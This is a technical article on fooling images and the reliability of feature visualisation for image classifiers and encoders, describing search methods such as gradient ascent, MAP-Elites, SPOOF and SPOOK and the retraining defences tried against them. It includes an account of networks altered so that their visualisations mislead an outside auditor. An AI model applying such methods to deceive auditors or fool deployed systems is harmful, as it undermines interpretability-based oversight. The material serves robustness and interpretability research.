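# Fooling images and the reliability of feature visualisation

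## What class outputs, feature visualisations and fooling images are

Feature visualisation is a family of methods for studying neural networks that process images. A researcher picks one part of a network, uses a computer to search for a synthetic picture that excites that part as strongly as possible, and takes the picture to show what the part has learned to respond to. A fooling image is a picture that receives a very high score for some class, such as "bell pepper", from a network that sorts images into classes, even though people see no bell pepper in it. Much the same search can produce either kind of picture. This raises the question of how much a recognisable picture proves, since unrecognisable ones can also excite a network very strongly.

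*Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced this search under the name activation maximisation. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, were to their knowledge the first to apply it to classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A year later, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) used related searches to produce pictures that people could not recognise, and called them "fooling images".

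### From pixels to a class score

An image classifier takes in an image as a list of numbers, one for each pixel in each colour, and returns a score for every class on a fixed list. It computes these scores through a chain of layers, each of which calculates new numbers from those in the layer before. The network that Simonyan and colleagues trained on 1.2 million photographs, sorted into 1,000 classes, is typical of the period. It begins with five convolutional layers, which slide small filters across their input. Each filter produces a map of numbers that are high wherever the local pattern matches the filter. The first layer has 64 filters and each of the next four has 256. Two fully connected layers follow, which drop the spatial arrangement. The first outputs 4,096 numbers and the second outputs 1,000, one per class.

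A unit is either a single neuron, which produces one number for a given image, or a channel, which is the whole map that one filter produces. That number or map is the unit's activation. Units in layers before the last are called hidden units.

The last layer's number for a class is its logit, written S_c(x) for class c and image x. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and has no natural scale. To turn the logits into probabilities, classifiers apply the softmax function:

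P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

The sum runs over all classes, so the results are positive and add up to one. P_c is the network's confidence in class c. It depends only on the differences between logits, since adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change P_c.

For example, a classifier with three classes, feather, donut and cat, might give an image logits of 5, 2 and 1, which makes the confidence in "feather" about 93.6%. If a second image has logits of 3, −4 and −5, its feather logit is lower, but the confidence in "feather" rises to about 99.9% because the other two logits have fallen further. Confidence in a class can therefore be nearly 100% when there is little evidence for that class, as long as there is even less for the other classes.

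Simonyan and colleagues chose to maximise the logit because a search for high confidence can succeed by pushing the other classes down. When they tried maximising confidence instead, the pictures were less clear. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, also got better pictures from logits but were less sure why. They suggested that the softmax may simply make the search harder. This is plausible because the rate at which P_c changes with its own logit is P_c(1 − P_c). When a noise image gives 1,000 classes equal shares, that rate is only about 0.001, so the search starts with a very small gradient. But a standard reformulation meant to ease that difficulty worked no better in their experience, which counts somewhat against the suggestion.

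An image made to raise one class's logit can also raise the logits of similar classes. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), a survey of the field, gives the example of an image made to raise the logit for "hartebeest", an African antelope. The image will probably raise the logit for "impala" too, and may raise it higher. The network could then classify the picture as an impala. It therefore matters whether a picture's "high score" is a logit or a confidence. The fooling images of 2014 came from searches for high confidence, whereas most class visualisations come from searches for a high logit.

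### Searching for an image

Training a network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine what each unit computes, while the training images stay as they are. Activation maximisation turns this round. The weights stay frozen and the image changes. If a(x) is the activation of the chosen unit for image x, the aim is

x* = argmax a(x)

that is, the image x* for which the activation is greatest. When the unit is a channel, a(x) has to be a single number that summarises the map, usually its average.

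Without a limit on the image's magnitude, this problem may have no solution. A first-layer unit computes a weighted sum of pixel values, so doubling those values doubles the part of the activation that depends on the image, and this can be repeated indefinitely. Erhan and colleagues therefore searched only among images of a fixed overall magnitude. For a first-layer unit, the best such image is a scaled copy of the unit's own filter. The method returns this image, which is a good sanity check because only in this case is the answer available directly.

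Deeper units allow no such shortcut, and the usual procedure is gradient ascent. It starts from an image of random noise. The computer works out, for every pixel, how much the activation would change if that pixel changed slightly; this collection of slopes is the gradient, and the algorithm that computes it (backpropagation) is the one that training uses. Every pixel then moves a small step in the direction that raises the activation, and the cycle begins again:

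xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε · ∂a/∂xₜ

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, ∂a/∂xₜ is the gradient at that image and ε sets the step size. The search stops when the activation levels off or reaches a target, or after a set number of steps.

Gradient ascent finds a local maximum, which may not be the highest one. Erhan and colleagues tested how much the starting point mattered by using nine different noise images for each unit, in networks trained on 28 × 28 pixel handwritten digits and 12 × 12 pixel photograph patches. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern. The results no longer agreed with 20 × 20 pixel patches, and they warned that it was perhaps unrealistic to expect a simple picture of a higher-layer unit as images grew. Classifiers now commonly take images of 224 × 224 pixels.

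On images of about that size, the bare search mostly yields noise. In the 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues, running it on the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a standard ImageNet classifier, produces fine, garish speckle that the network classifies as a bell pepper but no person would. This is a fooling image, and making it required no malicious intent or special skill.

Researchers who want readable pictures add a constraint. The simplest is a penalty R(x) that is large for images unlike photographs, so that they maximise a(x) − R(x) instead. Simonyan and colleagues penalised the sum of the squared pixel values. Other methods encode the image differently, shift and rotate it at random during the search, or generate the image with a second network. A feature visualisation therefore differs from a fooling image in the constraint and in what people see in the result, though the network's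 score can be high for both.

Adversarial examples are closely related to fooling images. They start from a real photograph, say of a school bus, which the search alters so slightly that people still see a bus while the network's label changes to "ostrich". Fooling images differ in that people generally see no class in them at all.

### The step from picture to concept

Suppose the search runs, with suitable constraints, on an output of Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier also known as GoogLeNet, and the picture shows feathers. This is the running example in *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024; first circulated in 2023). We can measure that the image excites the unit, and most viewers would judge that it shows feathers. The natural conclusion that the unit detects feathers goes further, because it is a claim about photographs the search never used. It implies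 that the unit will respond when feathers are present and won't respond when they are absent.

Feature visualisation was meant to show what a unit responds to. Erhan and colleagues thought that a unit's preferred pattern could be "a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing", and hoped that such pictures would "help understand the nature of the functions learned by the network". Olah and colleagues wrote that optimisation can be a powerful way to understand "what a model is really looking for". They argued that if a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, we can't tell from the photograph whether the bird or the branch caused the response. A search that starts from noise should add a branch only if branches raise the activation, so the resulting picture should show what causes the response rather than what merely tends to accompany the cause.

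That argument shows that the contents of the picture are causes of a high activation in that picture. It doesn't show whether they also cause high activations in photographs, and searching for higher activation tends to produce pictures unlike photographs. For example, *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) applied the method to a model that predicts brain responses to images. The optimised pictures drove the predicted response of a face-selective region about four times as high as a face photograph did. Olah and colleagues wrote that the method by itself will "never give a completely satisfactory understanding", and they wanted researchers to combine it with other tools.

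Researchers still infer what a feature represents from images like these. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) extracted features from the internal activations of an image classifier and used activation maximisation, along with a second visualisation technique, "to confirm their semantic meaning". For one feature, activation maximisation turned noise into round shapes and then into objects with the texture of a golf ball, which Flovik took as support for calling it the "golf ball" feature. Flovik also edited the network's weights and measured the effect on its predictions for test photographs, which is a different and better kind of evidence than the visualisations.

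Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, applied the method to pathology. They trained a classifier to sort microscope images of bowel tissue into nine types, maximised the logit of each type over 8,192 steps, and asked four pathologists to name the tissue in the resulting pictures and in real scans. The pathologists' agreement with one another, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.75 on the real scans and 0.31 on the synthetic pictures. Fat, with its large empty bubbles, was still easy to name in the synthetic pictures, but the pathologists had particular trouble telling smooth muscle from the connective tissue around tumours. Gustav, Wolf and colleagues treat the pictures as exploratory summaries of what the model has learned, without claiming that they explain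 its decisions.

### Why class outputs make the best test

To check an interpretation of a picture, we need to know by other means what the unit represents. For a classifier's outputs, we know this from the training labels, which tie the last layer's first number to the first class on the list, its second number to the second class, and so on. Simonyan and colleagues therefore knew in advance which unit to maximise to get a picture of a given class. They contrast this with earlier work on a network trained without labels, where the researchers needed a separate set of annotated images to find the unit responsible for a class.

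Hidden units have no labels to check a visualisation against. Olah and colleagues show one in GoogLeNet that responds to cats, foxes and cars. If a visualisation of that unit showed only a cat's face, a viewer could not tell from the picture that anything was missing. If it showed a jumble of fur and car bodywork, a viewer could not tell whether the unit responds to such a mixture or the search had failed. A picture of a donut is plainly wrong for the "feather" output, because the label states what the output should detect. Geirhos and colleagues therefore used the last layer of Inception-V1 for their check on ordinary networks.

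A class label records only what the output is supposed to respond to, and Inception-V1's first choice is correct for only about 69% of ImageNet's test photographs. An output that has learned to respond to nests as well as feathers might produce a picture with a nest in it, which would accurately show what the network responds to but would not match the label. Even if a method works on class outputs, it may not work on hidden units, which aren't trained to represent any particular concept. Failure on class outputs is more informative, because if a method misleads when the answer is known, there is little reason to trust it when nobody can check the answer.

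### Three findings that are easy to confuse

The doubts about feature visualisation rest on several results, which concern different networks and different pictures. Much of the confusion about "fooled" visualisations comes from treating three of these results as the same.

In 2014 Nguyen and colleagues showed that networks nobody had tampered with assign confidences of up to 99.99% to pictures in which people do not recognise the class. A high score therefore does not guarantee that people can see the object in the picture. This result alone does not show that recognisable visualisations mislead. A user who asks for a picture of a bell pepper and gets speckle learns little about the bell pepper output, but is unlikely to draw a false conclusion from the image.

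A decade later, Geirhos and colleagues altered networks so that a class output responded to photographs almost exactly as before, but its visualisation clearly showed something unrelated, such as a donut for "feather" or the Mona Lisa. They offer this as proof that a visualisation can fail to show what an output responds to. Altering a network this way requires someone with access to it and a motive to change it, which they say may rarely be plausible. The result matters in practice mainly to an outside auditor inspecting a network that somebody else has supplied, and it is not evidence that ordinary training produces such networks.

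Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary, unaltered Inception-V1. They visualised its class outputs with the method of Olah and colleagues and compared the activations these images caused, layer by layer, with those caused by photographs. Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, the activations for a visualisation of a class differed from those for photographs of that class about as much as the activations for photographs of other classes did. A picture made from the "feather" output may well show feathers, but the experiment casts doubt on whether the network reaches its "feather" score for that picture in the way it does for a photograph of a feather. If it doesn't, the picture is a poor guide to how the network handles photographs.

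## How fooling images are made, and which networks they fool

Nguyen and colleagues made fooling images with three different searches, which produced coloured static, bold repeating patterns, and blurry textures. All three searches aimed for high confidence rather than a high logit. They targeted two networks, LeNet and AlexNet. LeNet is a small network that sorts the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset into ten classes and gets fewer than 1% of them wrong. AlexNet is an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 classes, and its first choice is wrong for 42.6% of test photographs.

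### Evolving raw pixels

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a collection of images, alters some of them at random, and retains the alterations that improve a score, so it needs no gradients and no access to a network's weights. Nguyen and colleagues used a version called MAP-Elites, which searches for all the classes at once. It keeps an archive of the highest-confidence image found so far for each class. At each step, the algorithm copies an image from the archive, alters the copy and runs it through the network, which returns a confidence for every class. The copy replaces the archived image for any class in which its confidence is higher, so an altered copy of the best "lion" image can become the best "starfish" image.

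In the simplest setup, the algorithm works directly on pixel values. For AlexNet, each image has 256 × 256 pixels with three numbers per pixel (hue, saturation and brightness). These almost 200,000 numbers start as random noise. Each number has a 10% chance of changing at first, and that chance halves every 1,000 generations, so later changes are finer. An image's score is AlexNet's average confidence over ten crops and mirror images of it.

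LeNet was easy to fool. In fewer than 50 generations, every run produced an image for each digit that LeNet classified as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence, and none of the images looked like a digit. AlexNet was harder to fool. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was 21.59%, although the images for 45 classes reached at least 99%. Nguyen and colleagues had suspected that LeNet was easy to fool because MNIST has only 60,000 training images, against 1.3 million for ImageNet, and the AlexNet result seemed to fit. That result later turned out to depend heavily on how long the search ran.

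### Evolving patterns instead of pixels

The other evolutionary search used an encoding that favours regular shapes. A compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN, is a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates (x, y) and returns that pixel's colour. Applying it to every pixel draws the picture. Each node computes a simple function, such as a sine, a straight line or a Gaussian (a symmetrical bell curve). Feeding x through a Gaussian makes the left and right halves of the picture mirror each other, and feeding y through a sine repeats a pattern from top to bottom. Evolution alters the CPPN, for example by adding a node or changing a connection, and a single alteration can change the whole picture. Every CPPN starts without hidden nodes, so simple patterns come before complex ones.

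Nguyen and colleagues hoped that evolving CPPN pictures, with AlexNet's confidence deciding which ones to keep, would produce recognisable objects. Visitors to the website PicBreeder had already evolved CPPN pictures of objects that people could name by choosing the pictures they liked, and AlexNet's top label for these was often related to the object's name.

Instead, the search found many images that people would not recognise and that AlexNet classified with at least 99.99% confidence. After 5,000 generations, a quarter as many as the raw-pixel search ran, the median confidence across all classes was 88.11%. AlexNet's median confidence on 50,000 real test photographs was 60.3%, or 86.7% counting only those it classified correctly. A user therefore couldn't weed out fooling images by rejecting everything with low confidence. These figures don't show that AlexNet responds more strongly to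 patterns than to photographs, because the search selected its images for their high scores and nobody selected the photographs that way.

The search did worst on dogs and cats, which have far more ImageNet classes than, say, cars. Nguyen and colleagues offered two explanations. AlexNet saw more pictures of dogs and cats in training, which may make it harder to fool about them. Or the softmax may be responsible, because a pattern that raises the logit for "Japanese spaniel" will probably also raise the logit for "Blenheim spaniel", which keeps the confidence in both low. If so, the low confidences would not show that the network is robust, since the spaniel logits could all be high. Nguyen and colleagues did not test which explanation is right.

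### Following the gradient

Gradient ascent needs the network's weights but is much more direct. Nguyen and colleagues started from the average of all ImageNet images plus very slight noise, and stopped when the network's confidence in the target class reached 99.99%. They followed Simonyan and colleagues, who had not reported the network's confidence in their class pictures. Without a penalty on large pixel values, most of the new pictures were unrecognisable.

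Nguyen and colleagues then restored some constraints. When they shrank all the pixel values by 1% at each step, the pictures became more recognisable, and the average confidence for their examples was 98.6%. With more blurring at each step, many classes never reached 99% confidence, but some of the pictures were even clearer.

### Changing one pixel value at a time

In December 2025, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated both evolutionary searches on newer networks and added a much simpler search of their own. SPOOF starts from a black image and a target class c. It picks a pixel at random, picks one of its three colour channels, and draws a new value for it between 0 and 1. If x is the current image and x′ the altered one, the rule is

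x ← x′ if P_c(x′) > P_c(x)

where P_c is the confidence in class c. Otherwise SPOOF discards the change. It makes 50,000 such trials for each class, without an archive, a gradient or any constraint on what the image looks like.

They tested three ImageNet classifiers: AlexNet, ResNet-50 (a deeper convolutional network) and ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and relates the patches to one another). The table gives the median confidence across the 1,000 classes. For the evolutionary searches, the number of trials per class is an average, since MAP-Elites tests each image on every class at once.

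| Search | Trials per class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, budget of 2014 | 8,000 | 25.89% | 28.67% | 95.08% |
| Raw pixels, larger budget | 50,000 | 99.91% | 79.51% | 99.49% |
| CPPNs, budget of 2014 | 2,000 | 90.81% | 51.62% | 79.48% |
| CPPNs, larger budget | 50,000 | 99.15% | 81.82% | 92.41% |
| SPOOF | 50,000 | 96.85% | 98.02% | 99.61% |

With the original budgets, the AlexNet medians are close to the 2014 medians of 21.59% for raw pixels and 88.11% for CPPNs. With about six times as many trials, however, the raw-pixel search goes from failing on most AlexNet classes to reaching near-certainty on most of them. ImageNet's size therefore slowed the fooling of AlexNet with static but did not prevent it.

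SPOOF reached its scores by changing only 2.35% of the pixels on a black canvas for AlexNet, 1.25% for ResNet-50 and 3.62% for ViT-B/16. The whole AlexNet run took 12 minutes, compared with 74 hours for the CPPN search with the larger budget. SPOOF's mean confidence was lower than its median on AlexNet (75.42%) and ResNet-50 (79.53%) because the search failed for a minority of classes. It failed for hardly any classes on ViT-B/16, where the mean was 99.41%.

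Gupta and colleagues call ViT-B/16 the easiest of the three to fool. This is true for raw pixels and for SPOOF, which needed only 13,700 trials to reach a median of 95%, but AlexNet's medians are higher for CPPNs. The better classifier was not the harder one to fool, though testing one transformer doesn't show whether transformers in general are more vulnerable, because the three networks differ in more than their architecture.

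SPOOF also worked when it started from a white canvas, though more slowly, and did worst when it started from random noise. On LeNet, SPOOF reached 99.68% confidence but had to change 21.08% of the pixels in the much smaller MNIST image.

### Retraining against fooling images

An obvious remedy is to add fooling images to the training data as a separate class. Nguyen and colleagues tried this on both datasets, using CPPN images. For MNIST, they put 6,000 fooling images into an eleventh class and trained a new LeNet. They then evolved new images against that network, added 1,000 of them to the eleventh class, trained another network, and repeated this until they had 15 networks. The retrained networks labelled the old fooling images correctly, but evolution kept finding new ones. Median confidence in the new images fell to 72.52% for the fourth network and 76.13% for the seventh, but was back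 at 99.15% for the fifteenth. By then, about a quarter of the training images were fooling images.

Retraining had a different result on ImageNet. Nguyen and colleagues added a 1,001st class with 9,000 fooling images, about seven times as many as an ordinary class has, and trained a new AlexNet for 450,000 steps. When they ran the CPPN search against it, the median confidence fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. The error rate on photographs stayed at 42.6%. Retraining with fewer fooling images did not prevent fooling.

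Nguyen and colleagues gave the retrained AlexNet 70 recognisable pictures from PicBreeder, and it put 45 of them in the fooling class. It had evidently learned what CPPN pictures look like in general. They suggested that this is easier on ImageNet, where smooth computer-drawn patterns stand out from photographs, than on MNIST, where they look more like pen strokes. The fall to 11.7% is therefore less impressive as a defence, because the network also rejected recognisable pictures, and learning to reject the CPPN style would not necessarily lead it to reject static or scattered dots. The published test covers one round of retraining and only CPPN images.

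Gupta and colleagues retrained all three of their classifiers with 12,000 fooling images, 10,000 for training and 2,000 for validation. The results looked much worse than in the 2014 experiment. For AlexNet under the CPPN search, the closest match to that experiment, the median fell only from 90.81% to 83.97%. For ViT-B/16 it fell from 79.48% to 75.42%, and for ResNet-50 it rose from 51.62% to 60.05%. They conclude that retraining offers no meaningful resilience.

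That conclusion is too broad for the 2025 experiment, which retrained only the final layer and froze the rest. The final layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of the activations it receives. If the frozen layers turn a fooling image into activations much like those of a photograph, new weights in the final layer can do little to separate the two. In 2014, training could change every layer. The number of fooling images was nearly the same in both experiments, so the frozen layers are the most likely reason for the difference, although the length of training differed too. The 2025 results show that retraining only the final layer usually fails, but they don't overturn the 2014 ImageNet result.

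Retraining only the final layer worked in one case, the raw-pixel search on ResNet-50. The median fell from 79.51% to 2.60%, although Gupta and colleagues still counted the search as successful for 35.4% of the classes. ResNet-50's frozen layers presumably already distinguished dense noise from photographs, so a new final layer could use that distinction. SPOOF's medians after retraining were 97.24% on AlexNet, 99.72% on ResNet-50 and 99.99% on ViT-B/16, all slightly higher than before. But SPOOF had 150,000 trials per class against the retrained networks and only 50,000 against the originals, so we can't tell from these figures how much retraining slowed it down.

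Training a network on a fixed collection of fooling images gives limited protection, because a new search can find others. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, made the search part of the training. At each step, their method takes images that belong to none of the classes, searches for similar images that the network classifies with high confidence, and trains the network to spread its confidence evenly over all classes for those images. It also trains on adversarial examples made from the ordinary training images. They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, by altering unrelated images to raise the network's confidence and measuring how often a real test photograph still got a higher confidence than an altered image. This happened 1.6% of the time for an ordinary network, 42.0%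 for one trained on adversarial examples alone, and 84.3% for one trained with the combined method. The combined method lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 96.2% to 93.5%.

Augustin and colleagues also report that their networks typically became confident only once features of the class had appeared in the image. This is the best evidence here that training can reduce the problem. However, their attacks could move only a fixed, fairly small distance from a starting image, whereas SPOOF and the searches of 2014 can go anywhere in the space of images. Robustness near a sample of unrelated pictures doesn't imply robustness elsewhere.

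### Fooling encoders, which have no classes

Many image systems no longer rely on a classifier with a fixed list of classes. They use an encoder, a network that turns an image into a long list of numbers called an embedding. To compare two embeddings u and v, a system usually computes their cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and about 0 when they have nothing to do with each other. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images with their captions, has a second encoder for text, so it can score how well a caption fits an image. An image search then returns the images whose embeddings lie closest to that of the query. There are no class logits here, and fooling an encoder means getting a higher similarity than the competition does. That needn't be a high number in absolute terms. In CLIP, even a photograph and a fitting caption reach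 only about 0.3.

In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) looked for single images that each fit many captions. Their search raises the similarity for whichever target caption currently fits worst. They searched in three ways: gradient ascent from noise, gradient ascent from an existing picture with a limit on how far each pixel may change, and evolution. The evolutionary version alters a compressed code, which a decoder from the image generator Stable Diffusion turns into a picture, and it needs no access to CLIP's weights.

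The image that began as noise had a similarity of about 0.54 to each of the titles of ten famous paintings, while the paintings themselves scored about 0.3 for their own titles. With 25 ImageNet classes as targets, a single image outscored 99.92% of the test photographs in those classes when made from noise, 99.76% when made from a picture and 97.92% when made by evolution. Across the other 975 classes, which the search had not targeted, the three images outscored between 74% and 89% of the photographs on average. BLIP and SigLIP, two later models of the same general kind, were vulnerable too. The image that began as a picture still looks like that picture with some odd texture, so it counts as a fooling image only in the sense that what people see in it has nothing to do with the captions.

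Freiberger and colleagues also tried retraining, with a result similar to the one on MNIST. In every training batch they included random noise and a fooling image that evolved along with the model, both under a special label. The noise and the original fooling image then scored low, but a fooling image made from scratch for the retrained model scored about as high as the average photograph. They had more success shifting all the image and text embeddings towards each other, which narrows a systematic gap between the two. The old fooling images then outscored fewer than 4% of the photographs, but new ones made for the shifted model still outscored between 39% and 63%.

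In *SPOOK*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) applied the one-value-at-a-time search to two encoders. The search starts with a white canvas and keeps each change that raises the image's similarity to a chosen target, again with 50,000 trials. For OpenCLIP, an openly available version of CLIP, the targets were captions such as "a photo of a Irish water spaniel", one for each ImageNet class. DINOv3 is trained on images alone and can't process captions, so its target for each class was the average embedding of 50 photographs. An image succeeded if it was closer to its own target than to any of the other 999.

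This happened for 94.1% of the targets on OpenCLIP and 85.8% on DINOv3. On average, the search edited about 440 of the 150,528 colour values (0.29%) on OpenCLIP and about 920 (0.61%) on DINOv3. The resulting images look like a blank page with a few coloured dots. On OpenCLIP, their mean similarity to the captions was 0.33, compared with 0.27 for real photographs of the class. Larger versions of DINOv3 were harder to fool, with success rates of 96.5% for the smallest of the three sizes, 85.8% for the middle one and 72.5% for the largest.

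SPOOK's success on a white canvas depends on which dots it adds. When Gupta and colleagues made the same number of edits to each canvas with random positions and values, the success rate dropped to 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 targets. The starting canvas also matters. SPOOK succeeded for 35.3% of the targets on OpenCLIP and 69.4% on DINOv3 when it started from a black canvas, but for 0.1% on both when it started from random noise.

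They also tested whether the dots might be a faint version of the photograph, too weak for people to see. For this they blended each fooling image with a photograph of its target,

x(t) = (1 − t) · x_dots + t · x_photo

and measured the similarity as t went from 0 to 1. If the two images contained the same evidence, the similarity should stay high along the way. It dropped sharply instead, and recovered only near the photograph. Gupta and colleagues infer that dots and photographs reach the target by different routes. The test does count against the idea of a hidden photograph. But blending also fades the dots and puts a busy background behind them, and the dots tolerate very little disturbance of any kind, so the drop tells us less about the route than it might seem to.

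In a further test on 64 targets, small changes to the images made most of them fail. Ordinary JPEG compression cut the success rate from 93.8% to 14.1% on OpenCLIP and from 82.8% to zero on DINOv3. Cropping the images to their central 90% cut it to 4.7% on both. A service that compresses or crops every upload before encoding it would be safe from most of these images, but it might not be safe from images made to survive cropping. The 2014 searches on AlexNet averaged the confidence over ten crops and still found images that scored above 99%.

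### Fragments, dots and transfer between networks

Some fooling images contain features of their class. One CPPN image for "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, the image for "remote control" has a grid of buttons, and the one for "starfish" combines the orange of a starfish with the blue of water. Nguyen and colleagues thought that people would not name the class unprompted, but could often see why the network assigned it once they knew the label. Many of the images repeat such a feature many times. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand, the network's confidence often fell slightly, so the repetition was there at least partly because it raised the score. Separate runs also produced different patterns for the same class, so no single pattern shows everything the network responds to in that class.

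No one has pointed out such fragments in SPOOF or SPOOK images. One way to test whether this difference is more than visual is to show an image to a network it was not made for. The image should fool other networks too if it relies on features that many networks learn from photographs of the class, but not if it relies on peculiarities of one network's weights.

CPPN images transfer fairly well between networks. Nguyen and colleagues trained two copies of the ImageNet network that differed only in their random starting weights, and evolved 1,000 images against each. The two copies gave the same label to 64.4% of the images, although both were more than 99% confident for only 6.1%. Different architectures agreed less often. AlexNet gave the same label as GoogLeNet to 20.7% of the images made for GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet gave the same label as AlexNet to 17.3% of those made for AlexNet. With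 1,000 classes, both figures are far above chance. Using several networks at once did not prevent fooling. When images were scored by the average confidence of three different networks, evolution still reached 90% or more for 231 classes within 4,000 generations.

SPOOK images rarely work on a network other than the one they were made for. Those made for OpenCLIP succeeded on DINOv3 for 0.6% of the targets, and those made for DINOv3 succeeded on OpenCLIP for 0.2%. Even between two OpenCLIP models that cut the image into patches of different sizes, the rates were 1.1% in one direction and 0.4% in the other.

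Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, found cases of partial transfer between networks. The method starts from a photograph that the network classifies correctly and changes it as much as possible without changing the network's label, until the object looks like coloured noise. A second network gave the same label to about 97% of such images on MNIST, 36% on CIFAR-10 and 10% on ImageNet photographs. With still larger changes, the ImageNet figure fell to zero. Some of the transfer may come from remnants of the object in the original photograph, which would explain why it disappears as the changes grow.

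We would expect this pattern if fragments contain features that different networks recognise, while dots exploit the peculiarities of one network. But the comparison is loose, because AlexNet and GoogLeNet learned to classify the same photographs into the same 1,000 classes, whereas OpenCLIP and DINOv3 learned different tasks. A fair test would use CPPN images and dot images made for the same pair of networks.

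CPPN images are much more useful than SPOOF images for learning about a network. Red stitching on white is a partial clue to what AlexNet's "baseball" output responds to, and Nguyen and colleagues proposed the CPPN search as a visualisation method because its images can offer such clues. SPOOF's scattered dots give a person no usable clue. Yet with 50,000 trials per class, AlexNet's median confidence was similar for both, at 99.15% for CPPN images and 96.85% for SPOOF images. Much of what a viewer sees in either kind of image comes from the search, since a CPPN tends to draw regular shapes and SPOOF can only put dots on a blank canvas.

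## How a class score can be high without the class's visible features

An ImageNet classifier can be close to 100% confident that an image of a few dots on a black canvas shows a lion. Researchers have explained such scores in two main ways. One explanation is that training does little to constrain a network's scores on images unlike its training photographs, so a high score on such an image means little. The other is that the patterns behind the score help to identify the class in photographs, but people can't see them. Both explanations could be true, of different images or of the same one.

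### Regions much larger than the photographs in them

Nguyen and colleagues favoured the first explanation. A classifier is a discriminative model, so it learns p(y | x), the probability of each label y given an image x. This requires only boundaries between the classes, and those boundaries divide up the space of all possible images, including ones no camera would produce. Photographs of lions take up a tiny part of that space, but the region the classifier assigns to "lion" can extend far beyond them. The classifier may label an image deep inside that region "lion" with very high confidence, even if the image is far from any photograph of a lion.

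A generative model learns the joint probability p(x, y), which also gives p(x), the probability of the image itself. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that such a model might be harder to fool, because a system could lower its confidence whenever p(x) is low. They couldn't test this in 2014 because generative models did not yet scale to ImageNet.

A generative classifier doesn't discount improbable images automatically, however. It computes label probabilities with Bayes' theorem, which *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) gives as

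p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / Σ_j p(x | y_j) p(y_j)

The denominator is p(x), so the formula divides out the quantity that would reveal a fooling image. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common, and a photograph has a probability of 10⁻⁵ under "cat" and 10⁻⁷ under "dog". The confidence in "cat" is then 99%. Static with probabilities of 10⁻⁵⁰ and 10⁻⁵² also gets 99%. To reject the static, the system needs a good, separate estimate of p(x). But in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) cite reports of generative models that assigned high densities to images from outside the class they were meant to model.

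Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, tested a generative model that misclassified 0.88% of MNIST digits. After they changed each pixel by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, it misclassified 97.5%. This shows that a generative model can be easy to mislead, although the test used altered digits rather than fooling images. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reports that newer generative classifiers handle realistic changes in the data better than discriminative ones do, although those based on diffusion models are still too slow to be practical. Realistic changes are a much milder test than a search for whatever raises the score, so it remains unclear whether generative classifiers would resist fooling images.

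### How small contributions add up

The size of a class's region explains why high-scoring fooling images can exist, but not why simple searches find them so easily. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed an explanation that starts with a linear model.

Suppose a logit is a weighted sum of the 150,528 colour values in a 224 × 224 image. Half the weights are +0.01 and half are −0.01, scattered at random, so a plain grey image has a logit of 0. Suppose every value with a positive weight then rises by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, and every value with a negative weight falls by 0.01. Each change adds only 0.0001 to the logit, but together they add about 15. The image still looks grey because each value has moved by only two or three of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

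In general, the logit grows by

ε · m · n

where ε is the size of each change, m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of values. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. In this example, they would typically move the logit by about 0.0001 × √150,528, or 0.04. A search that follows the weights is therefore nearly 400 times as effective as random noise.

Fewer, larger changes can have the same effect. On a black canvas, raising 1,505 positively weighted values (1% of the total) from 0 to 1 also adds about 15 to the logit. Faint static and the scattered dots of SPOOF could therefore both raise the score in the same way.

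Real networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for this to matter. Many networks use ReLUs, for example, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. As a test, they treated a network as linear and moved every pixel of each MNIST test digit by 0.25 in the direction given by the gradient. This single step made the network misclassify 89.4% of the digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers.

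The linear explanation is incomplete, though. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the path from an image to its adversarial version crosses many linear pieces of the network, more than a path in a random direction does. Adding up contributions with one fixed set of weights therefore only roughly describes what a network does along that path.

A large number of pixels is not enough for a linear classifier to be fooled. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes two artificial classes of 100 × 100 images that a linear classifier separates perfectly. The usual procedure for making adversarial examples turns an image of one class into a genuine image of the other. For fooling to work, the weights must also form a pattern that people don't associate with the class. The scattered weights in the grey example do, but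 if they had formed a picture of a lion, the search would have produced a faint lion.

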